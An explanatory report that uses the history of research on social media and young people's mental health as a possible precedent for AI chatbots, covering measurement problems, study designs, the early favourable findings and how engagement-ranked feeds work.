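# Social media and young people's mental health as a precedent for AI chatbots

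## What is being compared, and how harm is measured

Social media means services where people hold accounts, see what other users post and react to it, such as Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. In the 2000s many adults welcomed these services as a way for young people to connect, but by 2026 much of that goodwill had gone. A jury found Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming young users' mental health, according to *World Happiness Report*, WellBeing International's commentary on the annual study of the same name. Australia raised the minimum age for ten platforms from 13 to 16 in December 2025, and the study itself, Helliwell, Layard and colleagues' *World Happiness Report 2026*, lists Denmark, France and Spain among the countries planning something similar. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does. Candice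 Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, argued in an April 2026 talk that banning teenagers from social media is a mistake, according to Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*.

People who worry about artificial intelligence now cite this history as a warning about chatbots. A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language using a language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. ChatGPT is the best known. A companion chatbot is one that its makers designed to be a friend, partner or confidant, or that its user mainly treats that way, so ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot for a teenager who confides in it every evening.

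Set out as an argument, the warning runs as follows.

1. Social media gave young people benefits that were quick and easy to see.
2. It also harmed many of them, and the harm took longer to appear.
3. By the time the harm was plain, social media had become hard to change.
4. Chatbots share the features that produced this sequence.

Good early impressions of chatbots are weak evidence that they are safe for young people, and the time to look for harm is before chatbots become as hard to change as social media.

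Even if all four premises of this argument, the precedent claim, are true, they do not show that chatbots harm anyone, only that a few happy years would not settle the matter. The argument depends most on the second premise, because without real harm from social media there is no precedent. The third rests partly on what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, calls a product trap, which is a product that people use because others do, though many would prefer that nobody used it. One way the fourth premise might fail is that a program one person talks to alone may not be able to create such a trap.

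### Two questions that often get merged

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, and his colleague Zachary Rausch are leading critics of social media. In *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough to cause changes* (2026), they separate two questions. The product safety question is whether social media as now offered is reasonably safe for the young people who use it, and they answer no. The historical trends question is whether the spread of social media caused a substantial part of the rise in adolescent mental illness after about 2010, and they answer yes.

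Public debate shifts between whether social media caused a historical rise in mental illness and whether it is safe for a child using it now. In *The great rewiring*, a review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, Odgers (2024) rejected the suggestion that digital technologies are "causing an epidemic of mental illness". Her conclusion concerns the historical trend and leaves open whether Instagram is safe for a 13-year-old today.

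An app can be unsafe without having caused most of a rise in depression. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 teenagers, 1,000 were depressed before a new app arrived and 2,000 are depressed ten years later. A thousand of the teenagers use the app heavily, and heavy use has made 100 of them depressed who would otherwise be well. The app is unsafe because it has made one heavy user in ten depressed, but it accounts for only 100 of the 1,000 extra cases. A post on the blog Replication Index makes this point against Haidt with the example of alcohol, which harms people on a huge scale without that harm explaining any particular trend.

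Comparing users with non-users can also miss harm that an app does to everyone. Suppose the app empties the park where the town's teenagers used to meet. Those who never opened an account lose as much as those who did, so the comparison would show no difference between them.

Haidt and Rausch use "reasonably safe" to mean that ordinary use neither puts young users at substantially higher risk of mental health problems nor regularly exposes them to serious direct harms, including cyberbullying, contact with sexual predators and drug sales. The communication scholar Jeffrey Hall (2024), in *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being*, excludes illegal acts, because people also commit them by telephone and post, and considers only what most users do most of the time. Some of the disagreement between the two camps comes from this difference in what they count.

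They may also disagree about how much proof is needed. Haidt and Rausch ask for the civil court standard, more likely than not, because they think making children wait until 16 for an account does little harm, while wrongly declaring the services safe does a great deal. Anyone who thinks teenagers benefit a lot from social media will see more harm in the wait. A low standard of proof helps less with the historical trends question because, as Haidt and Rausch concede, surveys and experiments run today cannot by themselves establish what changed a whole population over a decade ago.

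### Five measures of mental health

The cheapest measure is a symptom questionnaire, which is better for comparing how severe symptoms are than for counting how many people are ill. The PHQ-9, a common questionnaire for depression, has nine items about the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 3, so totals run from 0 to 27. Researchers often choose a cut-off and count everyone above it as depressed. *Comparison and application of depression screening tools for adolescents* reports that, among high-school students in Pennsylvania, the PHQ-9 correctly identified 89% of those with depression and 73% of those without. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 students were depressed, the questionnaire would flag 89 of them and 243 of the 900 who were not, so only about a quarter of the flagged students would have depression. The estimate also depends heavily on the cut-off. *Prevalence Estimation Using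 a Depression Screening Tool in the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey* reports that, in a large US health survey, the estimated share of people with major depression was 16.1% with a cut-off of 5 and 4.8% with a cut-off of 15.

A diagnosis comes from a clinician or, in research, from a structured interview that follows the official criteria. *Comparison of depression prevalence estimates in meta-analyses based on screening tools* explains that such interviews are the expected standard for classifying major depression, but they take so much time and money that researchers often use questionnaires instead. Diagnoses in medical records are easier to collect in bulk, but the records omit young people who never see a clinician, and the number of diagnoses rises when clinicians look for illness more actively. *What Can Trends in Emergency Department Visits Tell Us About Child Mental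 Health?* (Choi, Corredor-Waldron and colleagues, 2025) lists the relevant changes in the United States. In 2011 new guidelines recommended yearly depression screening for girls over 12, and from 2012 insurers had to pay for it. In 2013 a new edition of the psychiatric manual brought more conditions under the heading of depression. In October 2015 hospitals switched to a set of diagnostic codes about five times as large. Any of these changes could increase the number of diagnosed teenagers even if no teenager felt worse.

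Counts of hospital visits for self-harm depend on how staff record the cause of an injury, though they seem more reliable than measures of low mood because an injury is a distinct event. The 2015 codes required staff to state whether an injury was self-inflicted. Earlier, staff could leave this undetermined, so some injuries that would have been recorded as undetermined were now recorded as self-inflicted. Counts of suicidal thoughts depend even more on the coding rules. In October 2016 the bodies in charge of the codes advised hospitals to record such thoughts alongside another mental illness, which the old system had not allowed. Corredor-Waldron and Currie, in *To What Extent Are Trends in Teen Mental Health Driven by Changes in Reporting?*, traced the effects in New Jersey's hospital records.

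This matters because analysts often add suicidal thoughts, self-harm and attempts together as "suicidal behaviors". For every 100,000 Americans aged 10 to 19 in 2021, Choi and colleagues count 6.8 suicides, 382 emergency visits for self-harm and 892 visits at which staff recorded suicidal thoughts. If staff start recording suicidal thoughts more often, the increase can outweigh any other change in the total. Visit counts also miss an unknown number of people who never go to hospital. In a long-running US school survey, about 10% of students say they have attempted suicide, which is 17 times the rate of emergency visits for self-harm. Choi and colleagues say they do not know how to interpret the gap.

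Suicide is probably the most accurately recorded harm, but a coroner must still judge whether the person intended to die, which is often unclear after an overdose. Suicide is also rare, so the figures for one county, or for girls of one age in one state, vary a lot by chance. The rate also depends on access to lethal means as well as on despair, because a passing crisis can become fatal when there is a gun in the house.

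Life satisfaction is a rating, usually from 0 to 10, that people give their own lives. It includes unhappiness that never reaches a clinic, but an average can hide large differences between people. A class where everyone answers 7 has the same mean as one where half answer 10 and half answer 4. Satisfaction is also not the opposite of illness. Hall separates well-being (satisfaction, good moods, a sense of meaning) from ill-being (symptoms of depression and anxiety, loneliness). Haidt and Rausch complain that studies that combine the two can dilute an effect on depression until it disappears.

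Survey results also depend on who answers. In US surveys where parents answer for their children, reported unhappiness is so low and changes so little over time that Choi and colleagues suspect many parents do not notice their children's struggles.

Time on social media is hard to measure too. *The CAST-framework* (2026) points out that self-reported use matches phone logs only moderately well. Random errors make any link between use and mood look weaker than it is, but if unhappy people are more inclined to overestimate their hours, the errors make it look stronger.

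### Reading an effect, and looking for a cause

Questionnaires use different scales, so researchers convert differences in scores into standard deviations (SDs), which measure how spread out scores are within a group. In an example from Scientifically Sound's *Cohen's d* (2017), scores have an SD of 15, so a difference of 0.5 SD is 7.5 points. Two groups that far apart still overlap heavily. If scores follow a bell curve, about 31 in 100 people in the worse-off group do better than the average member of the other group.

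Researchers disagree about which effects count as "small", partly because a slight shift in everyone's scores can noticeably change how many people score above a cut-off. Suppose 10% of teenagers score above the cut-off for depression, and everyone's score then worsens by 0.2 standard deviations. Hardly anyone would notice the change in a single teenager, but the share above the cut-off would rise to about 14%.

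A correlation describes how closely two things go together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. If daily social media use has a standard deviation of two hours, depression scores have a standard deviation of five points, and the correlation between them is 0.1, a teenager who uses social media for two hours more than another will score half a point higher on average. Hours of use would account for only 1% of the variation in scores (the square of 0.1). A correlation can also be near zero when the relationship is curved, for example if teenagers who never use social media and those who use it all day both fare worse than light users.

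Heavy use and low mood can go together without the use causing the mood. Low mood may instead lead to heavy use, as when a boy scrolls because he is lonely. A third factor may also cause both, and Hall mentions poverty, existing poor mental health and lack of family support. Researchers can adjust for such factors, but only those they thought of and managed to measure. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, even for the same child.

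One remedy is a within-person study, which compares the same person at different times so that fixed differences between people cannot explain the result. For example, Ana might spend an hour a day on social media and score 4 for depression, while Ben spends four hours and scores 10. Across the two of them, more use goes with more symptoms. But if, over some months, Ana scores 4 in both her one-hour and her three-hour weeks, her own use makes no visible difference to her score, and the contrast with Ben probably reflects something else about their lives. The link within people can even have the opposite sign to the link between people (*Some socially poor but also some socially rich adolescents feel closer to their friends after using social media*). The design cannot rule out causes that come and go, such as exams or a break-up, and a study of weekly changes would miss damage that builds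 over years.

In a reduction experiment, researchers randomly assign some people to cut down on or stop using social media and compare them with the rest. For example, they might randomly choose 100 of 200 students to stop for three weeks. Because the choice is random, both groups have about the same number of lonely, poor and anxious students. If the students who stopped then average 8 on the questionnaire and the others average 9, stopping is the likely cause of the one-point difference. If the SD is five points, that difference is 0.2 SD.

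Such a result bears less clearly on the historical trends question. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, describes three mismatches between the trials and the historical claim. First, the trials test the effect of quitting social media, while the historical claim is about joining it. A girl who learned at 13 to compare herself with influencers may keep doing so after she quits. Second, most trials last one to three weeks, while real use lasts years. Third, in a typical trial one person quits while her friends stay on. They still show her posts and affect her mood, and they may make weekend plans in a group chat she no longer sees. Felton compares her to the only tenant who quits smoking in a badly ventilated building full of smokers, but stresses that the comparison does not mean social media is as harmful as cigarettes.

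A student who quits alone might go from 9 points to 8, while the same student in a school where everybody quits might go from 9 to 6. The historical claim depends on something like the larger effect, which Felton defines as the average difference, over a whole population, between everyone quitting and nobody quitting. The argument doesn't establish that this larger effect exists, only that small results from trials on individuals can't rule it out. Felton would like more trials that assign whole schools. For a parent deciding about one child, trials on individuals are still the more useful guide.

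A natural experiment relies on an outside event, instead of random assignment, to determine who is exposed. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages in 2004 and 2005, so for a time otherwise similar students had it or lacked it depending on where they studied. Suppose average symptoms rose from 6 to 7.5 points over a year at a college with Facebook, and from 6 to 6.5 at a college still waiting for it. Half a point of the rise at the first college would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of Facebook is one point. Because friends join together and the averages cover the whole college, this estimate includes effects on students who never signed up. It is valid only if symptoms at both colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. Other researchers use the spread of high-speed internet from place to place. They must also assume that faster connections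 affected mental health through social media, and not through the games, pornography and films that they also made available.

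## Why social media was first judged good for young people

Social media earned its good reputation between about 2004 and 2012, just after an earlier scare about the internet had faded. That scare began with *Internet Paradox* (Kraut, Patterson et al., 1998), which followed 169 people in 73 Pittsburgh households during their first year or two online. Robert Kraut, a social scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his team gave families a computer and an internet connection, recorded how much each person went online, and surveyed them before and after. Those who went online more came to talk less with their families, saw their social circles shrink, and became lonelier and more depressed. The team called this a paradox because participants went online largely to communicate, which usually does people good.

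Harmon (1998), in *Researchers Find Sad, Lonely World in Cyberspace*, reported that people who started out lonelier or more depressed did not go on to use the internet more, which is evidence against the idea that it simply attracted unhappy people. One weakness of the design was that every family got a connection, so the researchers could compare heavy users only with light ones. The effects were also small. An hour a week online was associated with a 1% increase in depression and a 0.4% increase in loneliness, according to the BBC's *Feeling depressed?* (1998).

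Whether or not the findings were small, they made headlines, including in a New York Times article by Harmon. Even *In Defense of the Internet*, by Shaw and Gant, called the study probably the most influential in internet research.

### How the first alarm faded

Kraut's team then followed up with 208 of the original participants, two to three years after they first went online, and reported in *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002) that the harm had mostly disappeared. An earlier version of the paper, Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues' *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (2001), compares the old and new results. Heavier use was no longer associated with a smaller social circle or less talk at home. Depressive symptoms had risen with use in the first 12 to 18 months but fell with use after that. The link with loneliness disappeared, and only stress still rose with use.

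The team also followed a new sample for a year from February 1998. It comprised 406 people, by the published count, whose households had recently bought a computer or a television. The researchers had planned an experiment in which a random half of the computer buyers got free internet service and the other half got $225. Within six months, 84% of the households given the money had gone online anyway, so the researchers compared heavier and lighter users instead. This time the heavier users gained friends, saw more of friends and family in person and were more often in a good mood.

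These averages hid differences by personality. Outgoing people who used the internet more became less lonely and gained self-esteem, while introverts who used it more became lonelier and lost self-esteem. Kraut and his colleagues called this pattern "rich get richer".

Kiesler and colleagues thought that the internet itself had probably changed. The number of Americans with access at home more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998, so a new user was far more likely to find friends and relatives online. They acknowledged that, because they had followed the same people over time, they could not separate the effects of a better internet from those of users' growing experience. In Carnegie Mellon News' *New Study Finds Internet Use To Be Less Depressing, But Stressful* (2001), Kraut was less guarded, calling the internet "a better place to be and live" than it had been in 1995.

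After this, anyone who raised a new alarm had to explain why it would not fade like the last one. It is hard to say how much this influenced opinion, but others simplified the story as they retold it. In a widely publicised review, *Social Consequences of the Internet for Adolescents* (2009), Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter, communication researchers at the University of Amsterdam, wrote that the follow-up had found that internet use improved social connectedness and well-being in Kraut's original sample. But Kraut's team had mostly found no lasting effect in that sample, along with more stress. The broad improvements came from the new sample, and the review left out the introverts.

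People could have drawn a different lesson from the episode. If changes in the technology and its users can make a finding of harm stop holding within three years, they can do the same to a finding of benefit.

### College students on Facebook

A 2007 article by Nicole Ellison, Charles Steinfield and Cliff Lampe of Michigan State University did the most to establish Facebook's benefits. *Does Facebook Use Predict College Students' Social Capital?* (Vanden Abeele, Antheunis and colleagues, 2018) credited that article with starting a decade of work on the subject. By then, other researchers had cited the 2007 article almost 9,000 times.

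Ellison and her colleagues were partly reacting to bad press about Facebook. Newspapers wrote mostly about students who posted embarrassing things without realising who could see them, and early academic work focused on privacy. Neither explained why so many students used the site every day. In April 2006 the researchers emailed a survey to 800 randomly chosen undergraduates at their university and got 286 replies. The students who replied were 20 on average, and 94% were on Facebook.

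The researchers studied social capital, the help and information that people can get through those they know. They divided it into three kinds. Bridging capital comes from loose acquaintances and a sense of belonging to a wider community. Bonding capital comes from close ties, such as someone who would lend you $100 in an emergency. "Maintained" capital, which the researchers added themselves, comes from old high-school acquaintances who might still do you a small favour. They measured Facebook use by combining a student's number of Facebook friends, daily minutes on the site, and agreement with statements such as "I would be sorry if Facebook shut down".

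Students who used Facebook more intensely had more of all three kinds of social capital, even after the researchers adjusted for background, self-esteem and satisfaction with university life. The contribution was modest. Adding Facebook use to the statistical model raised the share of variation it accounted for from 38% to 43% for bridging capital and from 19% to 22% for bonding capital. The link with bridging capital was strongest among students with low self-esteem or low satisfaction, the reverse of Kraut's pattern, which suggested that Facebook might help those who most needed it.

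Ellison and her colleagues acknowledged that a single survey could not show whether the Facebook use or the acquaintances came first. A less obvious but more important limitation for this report is that their survey, the most cited evidence for Facebook's benefits, provides very little evidence about mental health. It asked about self-esteem and satisfaction with university life, but the researchers used the answers to adjust their estimates and to see who gained most. They did not test whether Facebook changed either one, and they did not measure depression or anxiety.

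The social benefits also depended on how researchers measured them. Several of the bridging questions asked how warmly students felt about the university, and several of the Facebook questions asked the same about Facebook. A student who likes most things would score high on both, although adjusting for satisfaction with the university should remove some of that effect. Vanden Abeele and colleagues repeated the study and found the same links with the original measures. When they used structural measures, which concern the make-up of a person's network, the link was weak for bridging capital and absent for bonding capital, according to FORRT's replication catalogue entry *The Benefits of Facebook "Friends"*.

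The link with social capital also depended on how students used the site. *Connection strategies* (Ellison, Steinfield and Lampe, 2011), a later survey of 450 undergraduates, found that looking up information about people was associated with more social capital, but using Facebook to approach strangers or keep up with close friends was not.

In 2006, these students typically reported spending only 10 to 30 minutes a day on Facebook, and they used it far more to keep up with people they already knew than to meet new ones. Joining the college network required a university email address.

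### Teenagers on instant messenger

The favourable evidence about younger users came mostly from products other than social networking sites. Valkenburg and Peter reviewed a decade of research on adolescents and noted that most of it concerned instant messaging and public chat rooms. Instant messaging was a text conversation between people who had added each other as contacts. The review covered social networking sites such as Facebook mainly as another way to talk to friends.

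They explained the internet's improved record much as Kraut's team had. In one study from the 1990s, only 11% of adolescents were online, so a teenager who wanted company there had to talk to strangers. By the late 2000s, most Western teenagers had access, and 84% to 88% of adolescents in two studies used instant messaging to talk to existing friends. In *Internet Use and Well-Being in Adolescence* (2002), Gross and colleagues had already raised the underlying question of whether the internet replaces meaningful daily contact with close friends or creates more of it.

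Valkenburg and Peter thought that communicating online made teenagers happier, in three steps. First, typing hides faces and voices, so self-conscious teenagers find it easier to write about their worries and feelings. Second, sharing those things improves their friendships. Third, better friendships make them happier. The evidence was weaker for each later step. Many studies supported the claim that people confide more online. For the second step, Valkenburg and Peter had a study that followed teenagers for a year and found that those who confided more online went on to have better friendships. For the third, they admitted they had only "circumstantial evidence", although they wrote in the caption to their diagram that several studies had confirmed all three steps.

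The result of one of their own surveys depended on which variables they included. In *Internet Communication and Its Relation to Well-Being* (2007), which covered 816 adolescents, they first found that teenagers who communicated more online had lower well-being. The direct negative link disappeared once the model included closeness to friends and a tendency to talk to strangers. In that model, teenagers who communicated more online had closer friendships, which were in turn associated with higher well-being. This fits their theory, but the same pattern would appear if teenagers with close friends communicated more online simply because they had more people to message.

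Valkenburg and Peter found that the benefits appeared when teenagers talked to existing friends, while chatting with strangers or browsing alone had either no effect on well-being or a negative one. Boys seemed to gain more than girls because they found it harder to confide in person. Valkenburg and Peter also warned that the loss of inhibition behind these benefits could encourage harassment and cyberbullying, and they asked readers not to take the article as "a glorification of the Internet".

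The publicity made broader claims than the study. The Association for Psychological Science's press release, *Coming of Age on the Internet*, kept the warning about chat rooms but said some social scientists now believed the psychological benefits might outweigh the harms. CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, repeated this in *How the Internet is affecting teens' worlds* as something the study had shown. Valkenburg and Peter had explained why talking to friends online might help teenagers, but they had not weighed the benefits of the internet as a whole against its harms.

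### Facebook and the Arab uprisings

Most people never read these papers, but in early 2011 they heard that social media had helped bring down dictators. Wael Ghonim, a Google executive, had run a Facebook page that helped start the protests in Egypt, and the security service had held him blindfolded for 12 days. When President Hosni Mubarak resigned that February, Ghonim said he wanted to meet Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, and thank him. "If you want to liberate a society, just give them the Internet," he told CNN, in a clip that KUNC's *Social Media Advances 'Revolution' In Egypt* (2012) replayed.

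Journalists took up the theme. Weintraub (2011) concluded in *Wael Ghonim shares Revolution 2.0 experience on Ted Talks* that Twitter, YouTube and Facebook let citizens cut through propaganda and organise without fear of retribution. The Nation's *Revolution 2.0* was more careful. It celebrated the "media war" in its headline but noted Ghonim's view that people in the streets had powered the revolution.

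Doubts followed within months. In Nextgov's *Social media's role in Arab spring still unclear* (2011), experts warned that governments could flood Twitter with paid messages. They also said that researchers studied Twitter partly because its data were easy to handle, even though other sites were often more popular in Egypt. *Blogs and Bullets II* (Aday, Farrell and colleagues, 2012) analysed links that people had shared during the uprisings and found little sign that the links had played a significant role in protest inside the countries or in its spread across the region. They had done more to inform audiences abroad. About five years after the revolution, Ghonim himself told MIT Technology Review, in *Remaking Social Media for the Next Revolution*, that he had been wrong to think nothing could weaken the internet's power to help ordinary people.

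All of this shaped the general reputation of companies whose products teenagers were also using. It was not evidence about teenagers' moods, because a website that helps organise a protest in Cairo can still be bad for a 13-year-old in Ohio. *AI and the Evolution of Social Media* (Schneier and Sanders, 2024) contrasted the celebration of those years with front pages that by then blamed the same platforms for misinformation and risks to mental health.

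### The pediatricians' warning of 2011

In March 2011, the American Academy of Pediatrics published advice for doctors on children's use of social media. *The Impact of Social Media on Children, Adolescents, and Families* (O'Keeffe and Clarke-Pearson, 2011) began with the benefits: keeping up with friends and family, working together on homework, creative projects, and finding health information in private. According to the paper, cyberbullying was common and could lead to depression and even suicide. Other risks it listed were sexting, lost sleep, compulsive use and advertising based on children's browsing. It cited a poll in which 22% of teenagers logged on to their favourite site more than ten times a day.

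Their description of "Facebook depression" made the news. They defined it as depression that develops when young people spend a lot of time on social media and then show classic symptoms. In the Associated Press story *Docs warn about Facebook use and teen depression* (Tanner, 2011), O'Keeffe explained how it might happen. Friend counts and photos of happy-looking people give a skewed picture of other people's lives, and children who already feel bad about themselves may feel worse when they compare. Megan Moreno, a specialist in adolescent medicine, told Tanner that Facebook could make well-adjusted children feel more connected and have the opposite effect on those prone to depression. Both ideas are still part of the debate.

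But the evidence behind the warning was poor, and critics noticed within days. Collier (2011), in *'Facebook depression' claim is research-challenged*, reported that Joanne Davila, a psychologist whose work the warning had cited, said her study had nothing to do with Facebook depression. In newer, unpublished work, Davila had found no link between how often people used social networks and depressive symptoms. O'Keeffe also retreated, saying in an interview Collier quoted that Facebook might make things worse for children who were already struggling, but that there was no evidence it would suddenly give an ordinary teenager clinical depression. Hauk's *AAP Releases Clinical Report on the Impact of Social Media* (2012), a summary for family doctors, noted that the academy had used no system for rating evidence and had described no literature search.

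So the public heard a plausible warning together with a claim that its lead author would not fully defend. KQED's *Stirring up Facebook Fear* criticized news outlets for seizing, as usual, on the "fear factor", and Collier told parents not to fear Facebook, because it was just another place where existing problems could flare up. This response was reasonable given the evidence in 2011, but it also made it easy to treat the whole subject as one more technology panic.

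Even in its remedies, the academy assumed that the products were basically sound. It advised parents to talk to their children, learn the technology and make a family plan for going online, but it did not ask the companies to redesign anything.

### How good was the early judgement?

Much of the early research may well have been right about what it measured. Messaging friends probably did help some teenagers feel closer to them, and Facebook may have helped students keep in touch with old classmates. But these findings fell far short of showing that social media was good for young people overall.

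One gap in the early research was age. Facebook had opened a version for high schools in September 2005, seven months before Ellison's team surveyed undergraduates for the best-known study of the site, so its users were already getting younger than the people studied. The survey also included too few non-users for a useful comparison, only 18 of 286 students. Without an earlier survey to compare with, the researchers would also have missed any harm to the campus as a whole. And nobody could yet know what ten years of use from the age of 12 would do.

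Researchers may well have been right about social media as it was then, but the product soon changed. Valkenburg and Peter tied the benefits to conversations between existing friends, which became a smaller part of what social media offered once smartphones and ranked feeds took over. They had written that "when media use changes, its outcomes may change" to explain why the internet had become better for teenagers, but the same reasoning applied to any later change.

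But the charitable reading does not fully apply to Facebook. A later study of its staged launch across American colleges found that students' mental health got worse when the site arrived. Those students were about the same age as Ellison's and used much the same early product. The two results are compatible, because a student can gain 50 acquaintances from a website and become more depressed by comparing herself with them. Ellison's survey could detect the acquaintances, but none of its questions would have detected the depression.

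## How social media changed, and how it could do harm

When Nicole Ellison's team surveyed students about Facebook in April 2006, anyone who wanted news of a friend had to go to that friend's page. That September, Facebook launched the News Feed, a single list of friends' latest activity, and opened the site to anyone aged 13 or over with an email address. Also in 2006, the designer Aza Raskin devised endless scrolling, in which more items load as the reader nears the bottom of the page. Social media companies adopted it over the next few years, and readers no longer reached the end of a page, where they might have decided to stop.

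Facebook added the like button in February 2009. People could now show approval without writing anything, and a 14-year-old could compare how many likes she and her friend got on their photos. That June, Apple began letting other companies' apps send notifications to iPhones. The iPhone 4 followed in 2010 with a camera on the front, and Instagram launched that October as a photo editor with a social network attached. The share of Americans who owned a smartphone rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% by 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a ruling on whether Meta held a monopoly. Ellison's students had mostly used Facebook at a computer, but a teenager with a smartphone could use it on the bus, at dinner and in bed.

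Around 2011, Facebook replaced EdgeRank, its first formula for ordering the News Feed, with machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past behaviour, according to MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead*. The system relied mainly on likes, comments and shares until June 2015, when Facebook also began counting how long people spent on a post, according to Digiday's *‘Showing people what they want’*. From then on, someone who stared at an upsetting post gave Facebook a sign of interest even without clicking. Instagram switched from showing the newest posts first to a ranked feed in 2016.

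TikTok reached the United States in 2018 with a feed that did not depend on friends. Its "For You" page picks short videos from across the service based on what the user has watched. Meta copied the format as Reels, on Instagram in 2020 and on Facebook in 2021. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that by January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on friends' content. Meta had a reason to stress these figures, because it was arguing that it competed with TikTok and so had no monopoly. But they came from Meta's internal data, and the judge accepted them. They cover Americans in general, so the shares for teenagers may differ.

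Friends still talk to each other on these apps, but mostly in private messages and group chats, often by sending videos. The benefits that Valkenburg and Peter saw in messaging friends may therefore have survived. But a girl who opens Instagram to answer a friend now has to get past Reels, the app's short videos. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in the monopoly case that the company had put Reels in every tab.

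### How engagement ranking works

Engagement ranking orders what a user sees by how likely the user is to click, react, comment or keep watching. Facebook (2021) described how its own version works. The software first gathers posts from the user's friends, groups and pages since the last visit, plus some older ones the user has not seen. The average user has more than 1,000 of these a day, so a quick model cuts them to about 500. A more powerful model then predicts how likely the user is to like, comment on or share each post, among other actions, using clues such as the type of post and how often the user interacts with its author. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. Finally, it breaks up runs of similar items, such as several videos in a row.

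The formula is

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

where Σ means adding up over every kind of reaction. The probabilities come from the user's past behaviour. The weights express the company's view of which reactions matter, although Facebook also adjusted them somewhat for each user.

In January 2018 the head of Facebook's News Feed announced that the feed would favour posts that started conversations and "meaningful interactions" (Mosseri, 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together*). Mark Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive watching was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, which is close to Valkenburg and Peter's conclusion. Facebook also had a business motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reported that comments, likes and reshares had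 been falling and that the company was worried.

They also reported the points Facebook used to measure the change's success. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook adjusted these points for whether the people involved were friends or strangers. Because the points were used to measure success, they may not exactly match the weights in the ranking software. They are probably close for emoji reactions, because Nieman Lab (2021) reported that the ranking software counted one as worth five likes.

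Suppose a 15-year-old girl has two posts waiting in her feed. One is a friend's photo of a new puppy, and the other is a local page's claim that girls' football isn't a real sport. The scores below weight invented probabilities by the reported points.

| Reaction | Weight | Puppy: probability | Puppy: score | Football: probability | Football: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 0.30 | 5% | 0.05 |
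| Emoji reaction | 5 | 6% | 0.30 | 7% | 0.35 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 5% | 1.50 |
| Total | | | 0.90 | | 1.90 |

The football post ranks first, with more than twice the puppy post's score, even though the puppy post would get about twice as many responses. A furious comment earns as many points as a kind one. The puppy post would rank first only if a comment were worth less than five points. Giving angry reactions no points wouldn't change the order, because it would lower the football post's score by at most 0.35.

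Something like this seems to have happened on Facebook. In 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to the company that a post about things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on animals and self-care struggled. BuzzFeed was losing traffic and had a reason to complain, but Facebook's own data scientists also concluded that the change was rewarding outrage. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg was unwilling to launch one proposed fix widely if it significantly reduced these interactions. But Nieman Lab reported that when Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, people saw less misinformation and less disturbing content and were just as active as before.

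*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested Twitter's engagement ranking from outside the company. For each of 806 adult Twitter users, the researchers collected the ten tweets that the ranking would have put first and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. The researchers had expected the ranked tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, anxious or sad. Readers did report feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. They did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking chose. This is good evidence that engagement ranking changes what people see, but the study did not test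 whether a year of such tweets makes a teenager depressed.

How much anger the method promotes depends on what a company counts. X, formerly Twitter, still uses a weighted sum, but it includes posts from strangers and gives negative weights to blocks and reports (X, 2026). Viewing time matters more on video feeds, where people mostly watch. TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long a user would watch each video and whether they would like it or comment. *Pay Attention* (Michel and Gandon, 2024) describes the resulting loop, in which a service recommends something, records the response and uses it to choose what comes next. For example, a girl who watches one video about dieting to the end will probably get another.

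### Routes to harm

The best-supported explanation of how social media could harm teenagers is that endless videos and late notifications keep them awake, and tiredness makes them miserable. The effect of tiredness is well established, because teenagers' moods get worse when researchers cut their sleep for several nights. The evidence that social media keeps them awake is weaker. In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,391 American teenagers in autumn 2024, 45% said social media hurt their sleep (Nesi, *New data*). But teenagers who are already awake because they're anxious may also reach for their phones. A convincing test would remove phones from the bedrooms of randomly chosen teenagers, measure their sleep with wrist sensors, and check whether those who slept more also became happier.

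Social media might also make young people lonely by taking up time they would have spent with friends. This is hard to detect by comparing individuals, because sociable teenagers tend to both message and go out a lot, so heavy users don't look isolated. The harm may instead fall on whole groups, as when a town's teenagers stop meeting at the park. The best test would therefore compare whole schools or towns before and after most teenagers gained or lost access. American teenagers did spend less time together in person as smartphones spread, which fits the theory, but other changes in those years could also explain it.

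The pediatricians' 2011 warning had already covered comparison, in which flattering pictures of other people make a girl feel worse about her own body or life. The pictures then came mostly from people she knew. Today many come from strangers, and software picks them from millions because they hold attention. In short experiments, young women who look at idealised photos usually report feeling worse about their bodies straight afterwards. It is much less clear how often repeated viewing leads to depression or an eating disorder, and girls who already dislike their bodies may seek such pictures out. To find out, researchers would need to follow girls for years with a record of what their feeds contained, and the companies hold most of those records.

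Bullying clearly harms children, and those who are bullied are more likely to become depressed later. Social media lets a bully reach a victim at home, at any hour and in front of the whole school. Researchers don't know how much of the bullying on social media is additional and how much would otherwise have happened in person. To find out, they would have to count all bullying, online and offline, before and after access to social media changed.

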